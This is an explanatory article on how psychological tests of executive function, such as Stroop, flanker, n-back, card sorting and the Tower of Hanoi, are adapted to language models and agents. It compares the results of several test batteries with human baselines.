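# Planning and executive-function tests applied to AI agents: goal maintenance, inhibitory control and multi-step planning

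## Executive functions and how psychologists measure them

Executive functions are the abilities that regulate thought and action to reach a goal. People use them to resist habits, switch between tasks, hold information in mind while working on it, and plan. Psychologists measure these abilities with short, controlled tests. Since 2023, researchers have given adapted versions of these tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to the agents that developers build from those models to carry out long tasks on a computer.

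Diamond's review *Executive Functions* (2013) describes these functions as the mental processes people need when acting automatically or on instinct would be unwise, insufficient or impossible. One of its examples is a driver who means to run an errand on the way home but misses the turning and carries on along the usual route. The driver could still name the errand at once if asked, but for a few moments that goal stopped guiding the driving and habit took over.

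The idea of executive functions grew out of work with patients who had damage to the frontal lobes. Some did remarkably well on intelligence tests but could not manage their everyday lives. Clinicians found that such patients, as a group, had trouble with certain puzzles and sorting tasks, and these became the standard tests of executive function, though the evidence for them was thin. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* that researchers had often shown little more than that some frontal patients found a given test hard. Which ability the test measured remained largely a matter of opinion.

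### Three core functions, planning and goal maintenance

Diamond names three core functions: inhibitory control, working memory and cognitive flexibility. Inhibitory control is suppressing a habitual or automatic response in favour of the one the task requires. Psychologists call the response made strongest by habit or training the prepotent response. When literate adults see a printed word, their prepotent response is to read it. Working memory is holding information and manipulating it for a current purpose. Putting a list of digits into numerical order takes working memory, whereas repeating the list takes only short-term storage. Cognitive flexibility is changing one's perspective or approach. The tests mostly measure one part of it, set-shifting, which is abandoning a rule or routine that has stopped working and adopting another.

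Miyake and colleagues studied narrower versions of the same three functions, which they called inhibition, updating and shifting. Updating means replacing old items in working memory with newer ones. In one of their tests, students saw a series of letters and kept saying the last four aloud, dropping the oldest as each new one appeared. Miyake and colleagues use "inhibition" only for deliberately suppressing a prepotent response, while Diamond's "inhibitory control" also includes ignoring distractions, resisting temptation and finishing a dull job. This difference matters when interpreting a score, because a person or model's success at ignoring a misleading word does not show that they will finish a tedious task.

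Planning is working out the steps to a goal and their order. Diamond treats it as a higher-order function that people build from the three core functions. Friedman and Robbins (2021), in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, take a similar view and add other components, such as ordering subgoals. Miyake and colleagues left planning out of their three functions partly because it is harder to define precisely.

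Goal maintenance is keeping an assigned goal in control of behaviour over time and despite distraction. The three functions may have it in common, since every test of them requires the person to keep the instructions in mind throughout. Miyake and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the correlations they found between the functions. Their other explanation is that all three involve some form of inhibition.

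People can know a goal and still fail to act on it, as the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues found in an experiment that Diamond recounts. Participants followed items in one of two columns, and a plus sign meant to attend to the right-hand column and a minus sign to the left. One group heard instructions for this task only. The other group also heard instructions for a second task and was then told that they could ignore it for now. Everyone could state the plus-and-minus rule correctly, and everyone in the first group obeyed it. In the second group, almost all of those who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test neglected the rule, while almost nobody above the average did. Diamond attributes the neglect to the irrelevant task still cluttering working memory.

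### The classic tests and the logic of comparison

Seven tests come up repeatedly in research on language models.

| Test | What the person does | Ability it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour | Inhibitory control |
| Flanker | Responds to the middle item in a row and ignores its neighbours | Inhibitory control |
| Go/no-go | Presses a button for most items but holds back for one | Inhibitory control |
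| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Works out a sorting rule from feedback, and finds the new rule when it changes | Set-shifting |
| n-back | Judges whether each item matches the one shown *n* steps earlier | Working memory |
| Tower of London | Moves coloured beads between pegs to match a goal arrangement | Planning |
| Tower of Hanoi | Moves disks between pegs to a goal arrangement, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Planning |

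The last column gives the conventional view, but psychologists disagree about parts of it. Diamond notes that some even dispute whether the Stroop test requires inhibitory control.

A raw Stroop time is hard to interpret because someone may be slow for reasons other than the conflicting word, such as slow speech or difficulty telling the colours apart. Psychologists therefore compare two conditions that ideally differ only in how much control they demand, and use the difference to measure the ability. On congruent trials the irrelevant information agrees with the correct answer (the word BLUE in blue ink), while on incongruent trials it conflicts (BLUE in red ink). The interference effect is the loss of speed or accuracy on incongruent trials compared with congruent ones. Miyake and colleagues instead used rows of coloured asterisks as their baseline, and found that a conflicting word slowed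 students by 166 milliseconds on average, with individuals ranging from 50 to 315. A student who names all colours slowly is slow in both conditions, so subtracting one time from the other removes most of that slowness.

Psychologists can measure shifting in the same way. In the number–letter task, a pair such as 7G appears in one of four quadrants of a screen. The person judges whether the number is odd or even when the pair is in the upper two quadrants, and whether the letter is a vowel or a consonant when it is in the lower two. The students in Miyake's study first did each judgement in a separate block, then did a block in which the pair moved round the quadrants, so that half of the trials required a switch. Those trials took 546 milliseconds longer than trials in the single-judgement blocks. The difference does not measure switching alone, because the students also had to keep two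 rules ready in the mixed block.

Diamond gives a clearer example, a task now known as Hearts and Flowers. In one block, people always press the key on the same side as a picture, and in another they always press the key on the opposite side. Both blocks have one rule to remember, so the memory load is equal, but only the opposite-side block requires people to resist the tendency to press on the picture's side. Experimenters vary the order of the blocks so that practice does not favour either. Children between four and nine are slower and less accurate in the opposite-side block. Adults show no difference, which could mean that they have strong inhibitory control or that the test requires little of it. They find it easy to resist the same tendency on every trial, but much harder to switch back and forth between rules.

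Some tests are usually scored as a single total, with no comparison condition to subtract. Miyake and colleagues counted the moves each student took in the Tower of Hanoi. For card sorting, they counted perseverative errors, in which a person keeps applying a rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong.

### Why one test never measures one ability

Even with a careful comparison, the score partly reflects other skills. Psychologists can observe an executive function only when it controls some other process, such as reading, seeing colours or moving disks, and people differ in those processes too. This problem, called task impurity, affects construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

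Miyake and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving 137 university students nine tests, three for each function, and choosing tests that had little in common apart from the function. For inhibition, the students took the Stroop test and two others. In one, they had to avoid looking at a sudden cue. In the other, they had to withhold a response they were about to make when they heard a tone. The researchers then estimated a latent variable for each function, which represents statistically what its three tests had in common. No two of the nine tests correlated above .34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, partly because many such tests measure differences between people unreliably. The latent variables correlated more strongly, between .42 and .63. A statistical model with three related functions fitted the scores better than one that merged them into a single ability or one that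 treated them as unrelated.

Sambol, Suleyman and colleagues say this has become the most cited model of executive functions, but they doubt it. They suggest that the three functions may be specific skills that arise from similarities between the chosen tests, rather than general abilities. Miyake and colleagues chose dissimilar tests, which reduces that worry without removing it. They also caution that their sample consisted of young students and that the pattern might differ in other groups.

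Miyake and colleagues' second analysis is more useful to anyone who wants to borrow a test. They gave the same students several older, more complicated tests and examined which of the three functions predicted the scores. Perseverative errors in card sorting were related to shifting, much as psychologists had supposed. Scores on the Tower of Hanoi, which many had used as a test of planning, were related to inhibition.

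The explanation lies in how people solve the puzzle. Dividing the problem into smaller towers and keeping a stack of subgoals in mind guarantees the shortest solution, but this is demanding, and most people simply make whichever move brings the disks closer in appearance to the goal. This fails when the right move looks wrong because it takes a disk away from its final position or blocks the peg that another disk will need. In the two problems Miyake and colleagues used, 26 per cent of the moves in the shortest solutions took a disk away from its final position and 33 per cent blocked a goal peg, with some moves doing both. The obvious move misled the students at these points: 55 per cent of their first mistakes came where they needed to move a disk away from its final position, and 68 per cent where they needed to block a peg.

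Miyake and colleagues concluded that the Tower of Hanoi should not count as a planning test when it is given in its usual form and without advice on strategy. They thought people who worked through subgoals might depend less on inhibition and more on updating. The same puzzle can thus measure different abilities depending on the method used to solve it, and a language model may use a method that no student would.

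The relationships were also modest. The coefficient linking shifting to perseverative errors was .38, and the one linking inhibition to Tower of Hanoi moves was .37. Squared, these mean that each function accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation in the corresponding score, and other skills and chance accounted for the rest.

A test measures executive functions less well once people are familiar with it, because these functions matter most when a task is new. Diamond observes that people who have mastered a task often do it best with little deliberate control.

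### Language-model agents and the problem of the failed task

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It produces its output piece by piece. Its context is the text it can read as it produces each piece, including instructions and history. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is text before the answer in which they can work through the problem.

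Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it repeatedly. A tool might be a web search, a file editor or a way to run code. If the task is to repair a program, for example, the model might write a request to open a file. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the context, which the model reads before writing its next request. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

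An agent's context, reasoning trace and harness make it awkward to compare with a person. A person who hears a list of digits must hold them in mind because the sounds have gone, whereas digits given to a model remain in its context. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that models of the current design can reliably reproduce long sequences from context. It also suggests that a reasoning trace could in theory provide some executive control by selecting the information a task needs and working on it. A harness can provide some too, for instance by repeating the goal before every step. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal that includes executive functions among its ten faculties, compares using a harness to giving a person a calculator. The ability credited to the model then depends partly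 on the equipment.

Evaluators often test agents on whole tasks and record whether they succeed. This is the right measure for deciding whether to use an agent, but a poor guide to why it failed. Suppose a user tells an agent to make a program faster without changing its output format, and some hours later the agent returns a faster program with a different format. The instruction may have lost its influence as the context filled with other material, which would be a failure of goal maintenance. The agent may have fallen back on a format that was common in its training text, which would be a failure of inhibitory control. It may have persisted with an early approach after error messages showed that it could not work, or started with a plan that made the original format impossible to keep. It may also have lacked the necessary programming knowledge, in which case the failure need not involve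 any executive function.

Each fault gives the user the same wrong output, but the faults need very different remedies. A harness that repeats the instruction might fix the first fault but would not fix a bad plan. Burnell and colleagues argue that tests of particular abilities can help to explain such failures, and that evaluators should use them alongside trials on real work.

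## How a human test becomes a test for a language model

The n-back, for example, changes a lot when researchers convert it for a language model. In the 2-back version, a person sees letters one at a time and presses a key when the current letter matches the one two steps earlier. Each letter disappears before the next one arrives, and the person has only a moment to respond. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into text. The model reads a numbered series such as "1:G 2:V 3:g" and writes MATCH or NO MATCH for the latest letter. Here the answer is MATCH, because the third letter is the same as the first, ignoring case. The earlier letters and the model's earlier answers stay in its context, and there is no deadline.

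The rule is the same in both versions, but the model can use the numbering to look up the letter from two steps back. A wrong answer therefore must have some cause other than losing the letter.

### What the conversion changes

Some test stimuli are easier to put into text than others. The flanker test needs only a row of letters or arrows, which a model can read as they are. The Stroop test needs coloured ink, which plain text lacks, so Hou and colleagues gave the model a colour word with a separate label for its colour, and asked for the label. The conflict is then between two written words rather than between a word and the colour a person sees. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave their tests as both pictures and text to models that accept both. Pictures are closer to the original materials, but a model may fail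 because it misreads them.

Written words also replace key presses. In a go/no-go test, a person holds back by doing nothing, but the models in Hou's version had to write WITHHOLD, so both pressing and holding back required a response. For people, much of the difficulty is in stopping a movement that speed and repetition have made automatic, and the text version involves no movement.

Reaction times are also lost, although several tests depend on them. People take roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds on a flanker trial and rarely make a mistake, so the interference effect appears mostly as slower responses. De Langis and colleagues instead compared models' accuracy on congruent and incongruent trials, and the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. These are reasonable substitutes, but a loss of accuracy cannot be converted into a delay in milliseconds.

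The largest change is usually that the model can still see the earlier parts of the test. Hou and colleagues included a learning test in which people go through the same list of 16 words five times, recalling as many as they can each time. People recalled 7.2 words in the first round and gained about 1.5 in each later round. The models, which could still see the list, recalled 13.5 words in the first round and slightly fewer after that. The delay that should follow the learning rounds was only a label in the text, so Hou and colleagues do not treat the models' scores as estimates of learning or retention.

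In working-memory tests, Haznitrama and colleagues distinguish maintenance, or holding information in mind, from manipulation, which they take to include acting on that information to reach a goal. A model with the full history in its context doesn't need to maintain anything, so the test mainly measures manipulation. The researchers considered giving the model a summary of the current position at each turn, but that would have removed much of the manipulation it had to do. Having the full history affects card sorting less, because the sorting rule never appears there and the model still has to infer it from feedback.

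### Three batteries

Many of the results on language models come from three batteries, or sets of tests. De Langis and colleagues concentrated on working memory and added one test each of inhibitory control and set-shifting. Haznitrama and colleagues gave stronger models a battery of three tests called NeuroCognition. CogBattery, by Hou and colleagues, covers far more models and tests than the other two. Its 54 models are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run them.

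| | de Langis and colleagues | Haznitrama and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six open models of 2024 with 7 to 72 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2), plus a few reasoning and image-reading models | Ten models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 open-weight models from 23 families, with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters |
| Tests | Five of working memory, flanker, card sorting | Spatial search, card sorting, Raven's matrices (a pattern-reasoning test) | Thirteen, including digit span, n-back, operation span, Stroop, flanker and go/no-go |
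| Reasoning traces | None in the six main models; a separate comparison with reasoning models | Used on the spatial search and card sorting | Used by three of the 54 |
| Repetition | Thirty versions of each prompt | Three runs, or one for the matrices | One response per step |
| Human comparison | Averages from earlier studies | 11 people who took the same tests, or 9 for the text matrices | Mostly individual records from the study behind each test |

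None of the three includes a frontier model from late 2026. The closest are GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from the second half of 2025.

### Prompts, scoring and human baselines

Models can answer the same question differently when its wording or layout changes. De Langis and colleagues therefore paraphrased their instructions, varied details such as capitals, colons and line breaks, and averaged the results over thirty versions. Accuracy hardly changed across versions on the easiest tests but varied a good deal on the flanker test and card sorting. On tests like these, a researcher who tried only one prompt could easily have made a model look better or worse than it was.

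Even identical prompts can give different results. When Haznitrama and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro three times on the easier picture version of their spatial search, its scores averaged .41 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of .38. Hou and colleagues avoided this variation by using a setting that always picks the model's most probable output. That makes a result easier to repeat, but a single response doesn't show how much the model's answers would vary without that setting.

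Overall accuracy can be misleading. If a third of the letters in an n-back series are matches, a model that always writes NO MATCH is right two-thirds of the time. Sixteen of the 54 models in CogBattery gave the same answer almost every time on this test. Hou and colleagues could detect this because they counted hits (correct MATCH answers) separately from false alarms (incorrect MATCH answers), whereas de Langis and colleagues reported overall accuracy.

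Researchers also have to decide how to score a reply that contains no usable answer. Hou and colleagues count it as wrong. Haznitrama and colleagues exclude it from the model's error rate but still count it as one of the permitted guesses. On the easier picture search, about 63 of GLM 4.6V's 64 replies were unusable, and it scored zero. That score is evidence about the model's ability to read the picture or follow the answer format, but it is almost no evidence about its working memory.

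The three batteries also use very different human baselines. De Langis and colleagues used averages from earlier studies and call the results rough estimates. Hou and colleagues have mostly individual records, so they can compare errors condition by condition. But no human took their text versions, so a gap between models and people in CogBattery may come partly from converting the tests to text. Haznitrama and colleagues gave people the same tests as the models and, in one condition, showed them the full history, which the models also had. This is the closest match of the three, though the 11 participants were all between 18 and 29.

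### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues propose a stricter standard. Their framework lists six executive functions: goal setting and maintenance, planning, inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility, conflict resolution and working memory. The list includes Diamond's three core functions and places planning at the same level rather than above them. Conflict resolution means choosing an action when information, goals or possible responses conflict. Burnell and colleagues place ignoring distractions under a separate faculty, attention, but acknowledge that many psychologists consider it an executive function. A flanker score could reasonably go under attention or executive function.

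The proposal has three stages. Evaluators first give a system a broad range of tests for each faculty, varying in format and difficulty. They then give the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty and present the results as a profile. Burnell and colleagues also want each score to include an estimate of its uncertainty, since a poor prompt, a test that fails to isolate its faculty, or random variation between runs could distort it.

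*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also adapts human tests and divides cognition into ten parts, but it combines the parts into a single score. The ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on psychological testing, and each counts for a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. A single score makes progress easy to follow, but gains in knowledge could raise it while planning stayed the same.

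#### Contamination

Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to keep their test items private and have an independent party check them. This is to guard against contamination, where a model's training data includes the test items or their solutions. Classic psychological tests are especially at risk because psychologists have published their instructions, materials and results for decades. Hou and colleagues reused public trial sequences and, for some tests, the exact written items from the human study, and did not check for contamination.

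Haznitrama and colleagues generate new spatial search and card sorting problems for every run, so a model cannot simply recall the answers. But it may have read descriptions of how to do these tasks, in which case a new arrangement of cards is only partly a new problem. Burnell and colleagues include this kind of familiarity in their warning. It matters a good deal for executive functions, because people need them most when a task is new.

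#### Testing the model or the whole system

Burnell and colleagues argue that evaluators should test the whole system that people will use, including its built-in tools and other components. Developers often do not disclose how these components work, and outsiders may be unable to separate them. A score for the model alone would also be a poor predictor of the whole system's performance. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also has specialised parts, which nobody insists on testing separately.

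A tool can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues point out that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of internet searching if the system can go online. Similarly, a program that stores every letter in an n-back series and compares the right pair would leave the model with very little to do. Burnell and colleagues think that evaluators must settle such cases test by test, and that people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

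The test setup can also affect the results of frontier models. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts agents into interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on it, but only with a special test setup, so the score reflects both the model and the setup.

Reasoning traces raise a similar question, because the model produces them itself but can also use them as scratch paper. In Haznitrama and colleagues' spatial search, the models could write out their reasoning before every move, while the human participants could not take notes. Whether this is fair depends on whether a trace counts as silent thought or as writing. The framework's rule about equal tools does not settle this, because applying the rule requires first deciding whether a trace is a tool.

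#### The hackathon

In March 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, opened a hackathon to produce tests for the framework. Burnell and colleagues chose the five faculties where they saw the largest gaps in existing evaluation, including executive functions. The prizes totaled $200,000, including two awards of $10,000 in each of the five tracks.

Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won a prize in the executive-functions track of a DeepMind hackathon. One of its two designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may need a new strategy. In one game, a Claude Haiku model had spent five days on a farm it could no longer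 finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

The battle games involve teams of three creatures whose strengths against one another are hidden. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns checking the alternatives. By the time it committed, the game had reversed the creatures' strengths, and the model did not explore again. All five human testers found the games easy.

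These games are new, which reduces the risk of contamination, and they resemble an agent's work more than a row of letters does. But they are harder to interpret than the classic tests. The designer attributes Qwen's loss to a mixture of weak working memory and weak flexibility, but has no comparison condition that could separate the two. The designer also concedes that Turn Bench does not closely match real use or show that its results hold when the prompts change.

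*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entrant's planning test, in which the model schedules employees' shifts. Optimisation software can calculate the best possible schedule, so the evaluator has an exact standard for judging the model's plan. With pass-or-fail scoring, a workable schedule could pass even if it were far from the best one.

### Working-memory tests with the history in view

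If visible history removes the need to remember, models should repeat information very well but do less well when they have to change it. Digit span allows a direct comparison, because people and models can repeat the same kind of list forwards or in reverse.

De Langis and colleagues found that their six models repeated 50 digits in order with 99 or 100 per cent accuracy, whereas people typically manage about seven digits. Reversing the list was much harder for the models. With 15 digits, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 83 per cent of the time, Gemma 2 27B 59 per cent and Qwen2 72B 51 per cent. The three smaller models ranged from zero to 21 per cent. Most people can reverse only about five digits, but the models had every digit in their input and made their mistakes in rearranging them.

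Hou and colleagues found the same pattern with shorter lists and weaker models. When repeating nine digits in order, the models averaged 75 per cent and people 33 per cent. When repeating only three digits in reverse, the models averaged 61 per cent and people 96 per cent. Overall, reversing the digits lowered the models' scores by 42 percentage points and people's by 5. This difference was smaller, but still present, among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters.

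Reasoning traces did not reliably solve the problem. De Langis and colleagues compared Llama and Qwen models with and without them. The traces improved backward digit span in some of the weaker models, but not to perfect accuracy. They did not consistently improve reading span, in which the model judges whether sentences make sense while remembering a word after each one. Some traces repeated nearly identical steps without reaching an answer, even though the task was simple.

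#### Why two studies disagree about operation span

Operation span adds a second task in much the same way. The person or model checks a piece of arithmetic, reads an item to remember, and repeats this several times before recalling all the items. De Langis and colleagues report accuracies from 92 to 99 per cent for their six models, against about 53 per cent for people. Hou and colleagues report the opposite order, with 58 per cent for models and 76 per cent for people.

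Most of the conflict comes from the choice of models. The smallest model in de Langis's main comparison has 7 billion parameters, while CogBattery includes models as small as 0.36 billion. Hou and colleagues also looked separately at the 33 models that could recall at least half the letters in three-letter lists. These averaged about 7 points above people, which could be due to chance. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters averaged roughly 91 per cent, which is 14 points above people and close to the figures from de Langis and colleagues.

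The human baselines also differ. De Langis and colleagues estimated theirs from the averages in one earlier experiment, while Hou and colleagues used records from 438 people. Hou and colleagues also gave credit for a letter only in its correct position, whereas de Langis and colleagues counted the items recalled. These choices affect the size of the models' lead, but models scoring above 90 per cent would exceed either human average. The lower model average in CogBattery is mostly due to the many small models that cannot do the task at all.

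#### What an n-back error means

Early researchers often interpreted falling n-back scores as a limit on models' working memory. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, looked for the cause in attention, the mechanism a model uses to weight each earlier part of its context. They trained simple models on the n-back and found that attention gradually settled on the letter *n* steps back, but became more spread out as *n* grew. They suggest that this spreading may explain why accuracy falls, though their evidence is a correlation and doesn't establish the cause.

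De Langis and colleagues judged their six models to be roughly human-like on this test. The models scored between 68 and 89 per cent on the 2-back, where people scored about 91 per cent, and between 67 and 85 per cent on the 3-back, where people scored about 75 per cent. The resemblance looks weaker in Hou and colleagues' results, which count hits and false alarms separately. Both people and models were more likely to answer MATCH to a lure, a letter that had appeared recently but at the wrong distance, than to an ordinary non-matching letter. But the models also answered MATCH to 33 per cent of the ordinary letters, compared with 7 per cent for people. They accepted true matches only 5 percentage points more often than lures, while for people the difference was 37 points.

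Someone with a limited memory should mostly give false alarms to letters that are nearly right. Frequent false alarms to ordinary letters suggest that many models were not making the required comparison. According to Hou and colleagues, a 2025 study of eight models by Hu and Lewis similarly concluded that n-back failures can come from misunderstanding the task rather than from a lack of capacity. For instance, a model that compared each letter with the one immediately before it would score badly on the 2-back however much it could remember.

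Larger models were no better in this respect. Of the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, seven made more false alarms to ordinary letters than people did. The three models that wrote reasoning traces did much better, although none had more than 14 billion parameters. They were the only models to separate matches from lures better than people did, and the only ones to reach 80 per cent accuracy when matches and non-matches counted equally. Writing out which two letters to compare may explain their advantage, but these models were also trained differently from the rest, and there were only three of them.

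#### Spatial search

In Haznitrama and colleagues' spatial search, a token is hidden in one of several boxes, and the player opens boxes one at a time to find it. Once found, the token moves to a box that has not held it before. The easy version has eight boxes and one token. The hard version has twelve boxes and two different tokens, and the player has 144 guesses to find each token once in every box, for a total of 24 finds. A good player keeps track of which boxes are known to be empty and which have already held each token.

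The score multiplies the share of tokens found by the share of guesses that were free of avoidable errors:

score = (tokens found ÷ tokens required) × (1 − errors ÷ valid guesses)

A model makes an error when it reopens a box known to be empty, opens one that can no longer hold a token, or names one that does not exist. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, found all 24 tokens in the hard text version but scored .76 because about a quarter of its guesses were errors.

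The human results confirmed that visible history changes the test. Participants averaged .90 across all versions when they had to remember their earlier moves and .98 when they could see them. Those asked about their mistakes blamed forgetting. On the hard text version, seeing their moves raised the average from .84 to .97. Claude Sonnet 4 scored .87 on this version. The fair comparison is with the people who averaged .97, because the model could also see its earlier moves.

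By that standard, five of the ten models matched or exceeded people on the hard text version. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 1.00 in all three runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Grok models scored at least .98. The other five scored between .54 and .87. The visible history therefore made the task almost trivial for the strongest models of 2025, but weaker ones still made errors in tracking the state of the boxes.

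Scores fell sharply when the researchers showed the boxes only as a picture. On the hard version, Gemini 3 Pro dropped to .79, GPT-5 to .63 and Claude Sonnet 4 to .005, while people with the history in view averaged .96. Adding text to the picture brought GPT-5's score back to .99. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering, whereas models struggle to manipulate information they already have.

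The errors support this for only some models. On the hard picture version, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always named a real box, but nearly half its guesses were repeats or boxes that could no longer hold a token, which is a failure to keep track of the search. Claude Sonnet 4 named a box that did not exist in about 83 of its 144 guesses and gave no usable answer in another 44. Haznitrama and colleagues class such errors as failures to read the picture or follow instructions. A low score on the picture version can therefore reflect poor manipulation in one model and poor picture-reading in another, and only the breakdown of errors shows which.

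## Suppressing a habitual response

A test of inhibitory control needs a wrong answer that comes more easily than the right one. Otherwise there is nothing to suppress, and a mistake shows only that the task was hard. The Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tests use different methods to make the wrong answer come more easily, and a method that works on people may not work on models.

### Where the habit comes from

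The Stroop test relies on people's existing habit of reading. In *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, Suketu Patel, a doctoral candidate in psychology at the City University of New York, told Dolan (2026) that language models are in a similar position because they have had far more training in reading words than in naming colours.

This makes sense for a model given a picture. In the text version that Hou and colleagues used, the model might receive the word RED with a label giving its colour as BLUE, and should answer BLUE. The model reads both as text, so it is less clear why the word should come more easily than the colour.

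The flanker test can create a competing response through its instructions, without relying on an existing habit. In the version de Langis and colleagues adapted, the test-taker gives one response if the middle letter is X or C and another if it is B or V. In B B C B B, the first response is correct because the middle letter is C, but the four Bs around it are assigned to the second. In a congruent trial, such as X X C X X, the neighbouring letters differ from the middle one but are assigned to the same response.

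A go/no-go task builds up a habit during the test. If the go colour is green, the model should write PRESS when it sees GREEN and WITHHOLD when it sees BLUE. For a person, the habit is the repeated movement, and the nearest equivalent in a model would be a tendency to continue the run of PRESS answers in its context.

### Results from the text versions

Conflict reduced models' accuracy much more than people's on the Stroop test. Hou and colleagues tested 54 open models, whose average accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent on congruent trials to 55.5 per cent on incongruent ones. People's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. In most of their mistakes, the models gave the word instead of the label. This happened on 37.6 per cent of incongruent trials, compared with 4.2 per cent for people.

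The other two tests give a different picture, and so do the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters.

| Results from Hou and colleagues | People | All 54 models | Nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors on incongruent trials | 5 points | 37 points | about 9 points |
| Flanker: extra errors on incongruent trials | 6 points | 12 points | about 16 points |
| Go/no-go: wrong presses on no-go trials | 21% | 25% | 0% |

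Some of the 37-point Stroop effect may come from models misunderstanding the task rather than failing to suppress a habitual response. A model that reported the word every time would score 100 per cent on congruent trials and zero on incongruent ones. This would produce the largest possible interference effect even if the model had never tried to suppress anything. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a good congruent score doesn't prove a model understood the task, because reading the word also gives the right answer on those trials.

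Among the nine largest models, the interference effect was only about 4 points larger than in people, with an uncertainty range from 3 points smaller to 14 points larger. Only three of the nine showed more interference than people did. Much of the large average effect therefore comes from the smaller models in the battery, although Hou and colleagues did not find a reliable overall trend with size.

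The flanker average, which is close to the human figure, is misleading in the opposite direction because only 18 of the 54 models did better than chance on congruent trials, and a model that is guessing can't show interference. Those 18 models lost about 32 points more than people did when the neighbours conflicted with the target.

This fits better with the results from de Langis and colleagues, whose six models scored between 40 and 60 per cent on incongruent trials, where people score between 93 and 96 per cent. Guessing between the two possible responses would give about 50 per cent, but Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six, was not simply guessing, since it scored 94 per cent on congruent trials and 47 per cent on incongruent ones. Even when the models answered an incongruent trial correctly, they gave the correct answer a lower probability than on congruent trials, so the neighbours still had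 an effect that accuracy alone would have missed.

Reasoning traces removed most of this interference. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason scored 91 per cent on incongruent trials, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters went from 64 to 98.5 per cent when it could write a trace. The traces were long for such a simple task, often thousands of tokens (short pieces of text). They were just as long on congruent trials, where it hardly matters which letter the model uses. One trace included reasoning about whether the middle letter might be the third in the sequence rather than the exact centre. The models seem to have worked out the answer as a small problem, whereas a person responds in about half a second.

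The models' wrong presses on the go/no-go task did not differ reliably from people's, and the nine largest models made none. These perfect scores show that large models can follow the rule, but they are not evidence of better self-control, because the models had no movement to stop and so may have had very little habit to resist.

### Longer lists of coloured words

The most widely reported test of inhibitory control in language models used a longer version of the Stroop test, presented as pictures. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026. The transformer in the title is the design behind most current language models, and it relies on the attention mechanism.

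Each picture contained a list of one to 40 words, and the model had to either read the words or name their colours. There were five kinds of list. One had only words that matched their colours, one had only words that conflicted with their colours, and one mixed both. The other two were controls, one with neutral office words and one with strings of the letter X.

In a Stroop test where every word conflicted with its colour, GPT-4o named 91 per cent of the colours correctly with five words, 57 per cent with ten and 15 per cent with 40, according to the PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test*. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that GPT-4o scored 22 per cent and Claude 76 per cent with 20 words. Claude fell to 24 per cent with 40 words. People stay at around 95 per cent even in tests lasting up to an hour.

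Mixed lists were even harder, and PNAS Nexus reports that accuracy on their conflicting words dropped to nearly zero. Dolan gives scores of 1 per cent for GPT-4o at 20 and 40 words and 10 per cent for Claude at 40, but labels these scores as incongruent-list results. They appear to be from the mixed lists, since they match the press release's description of mixed lists and contradict its figures for fully conflicting ones.

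People also find mixtures difficult, as in the Hearts and Flowers task, but there may be an additional reason for a model, which can see its earlier answers as it writes each new one. When a word matches its colour, reading the word and naming the colour give the same answer, so the model's earlier answers are a poorer guide to which task it should be doing.

The models read the words on the control lists almost perfectly, and heise's *Stroop effect* reports that they named the colours of the X strings with no errors. The number of Xs matched the number of letters in the colour words, so the strings took up similar space. The models could evidently find the items in a long list, see their colours and report them in order. They failed when the items were words for other colours, and Dolan reports that during these failures they went back to reading the text.

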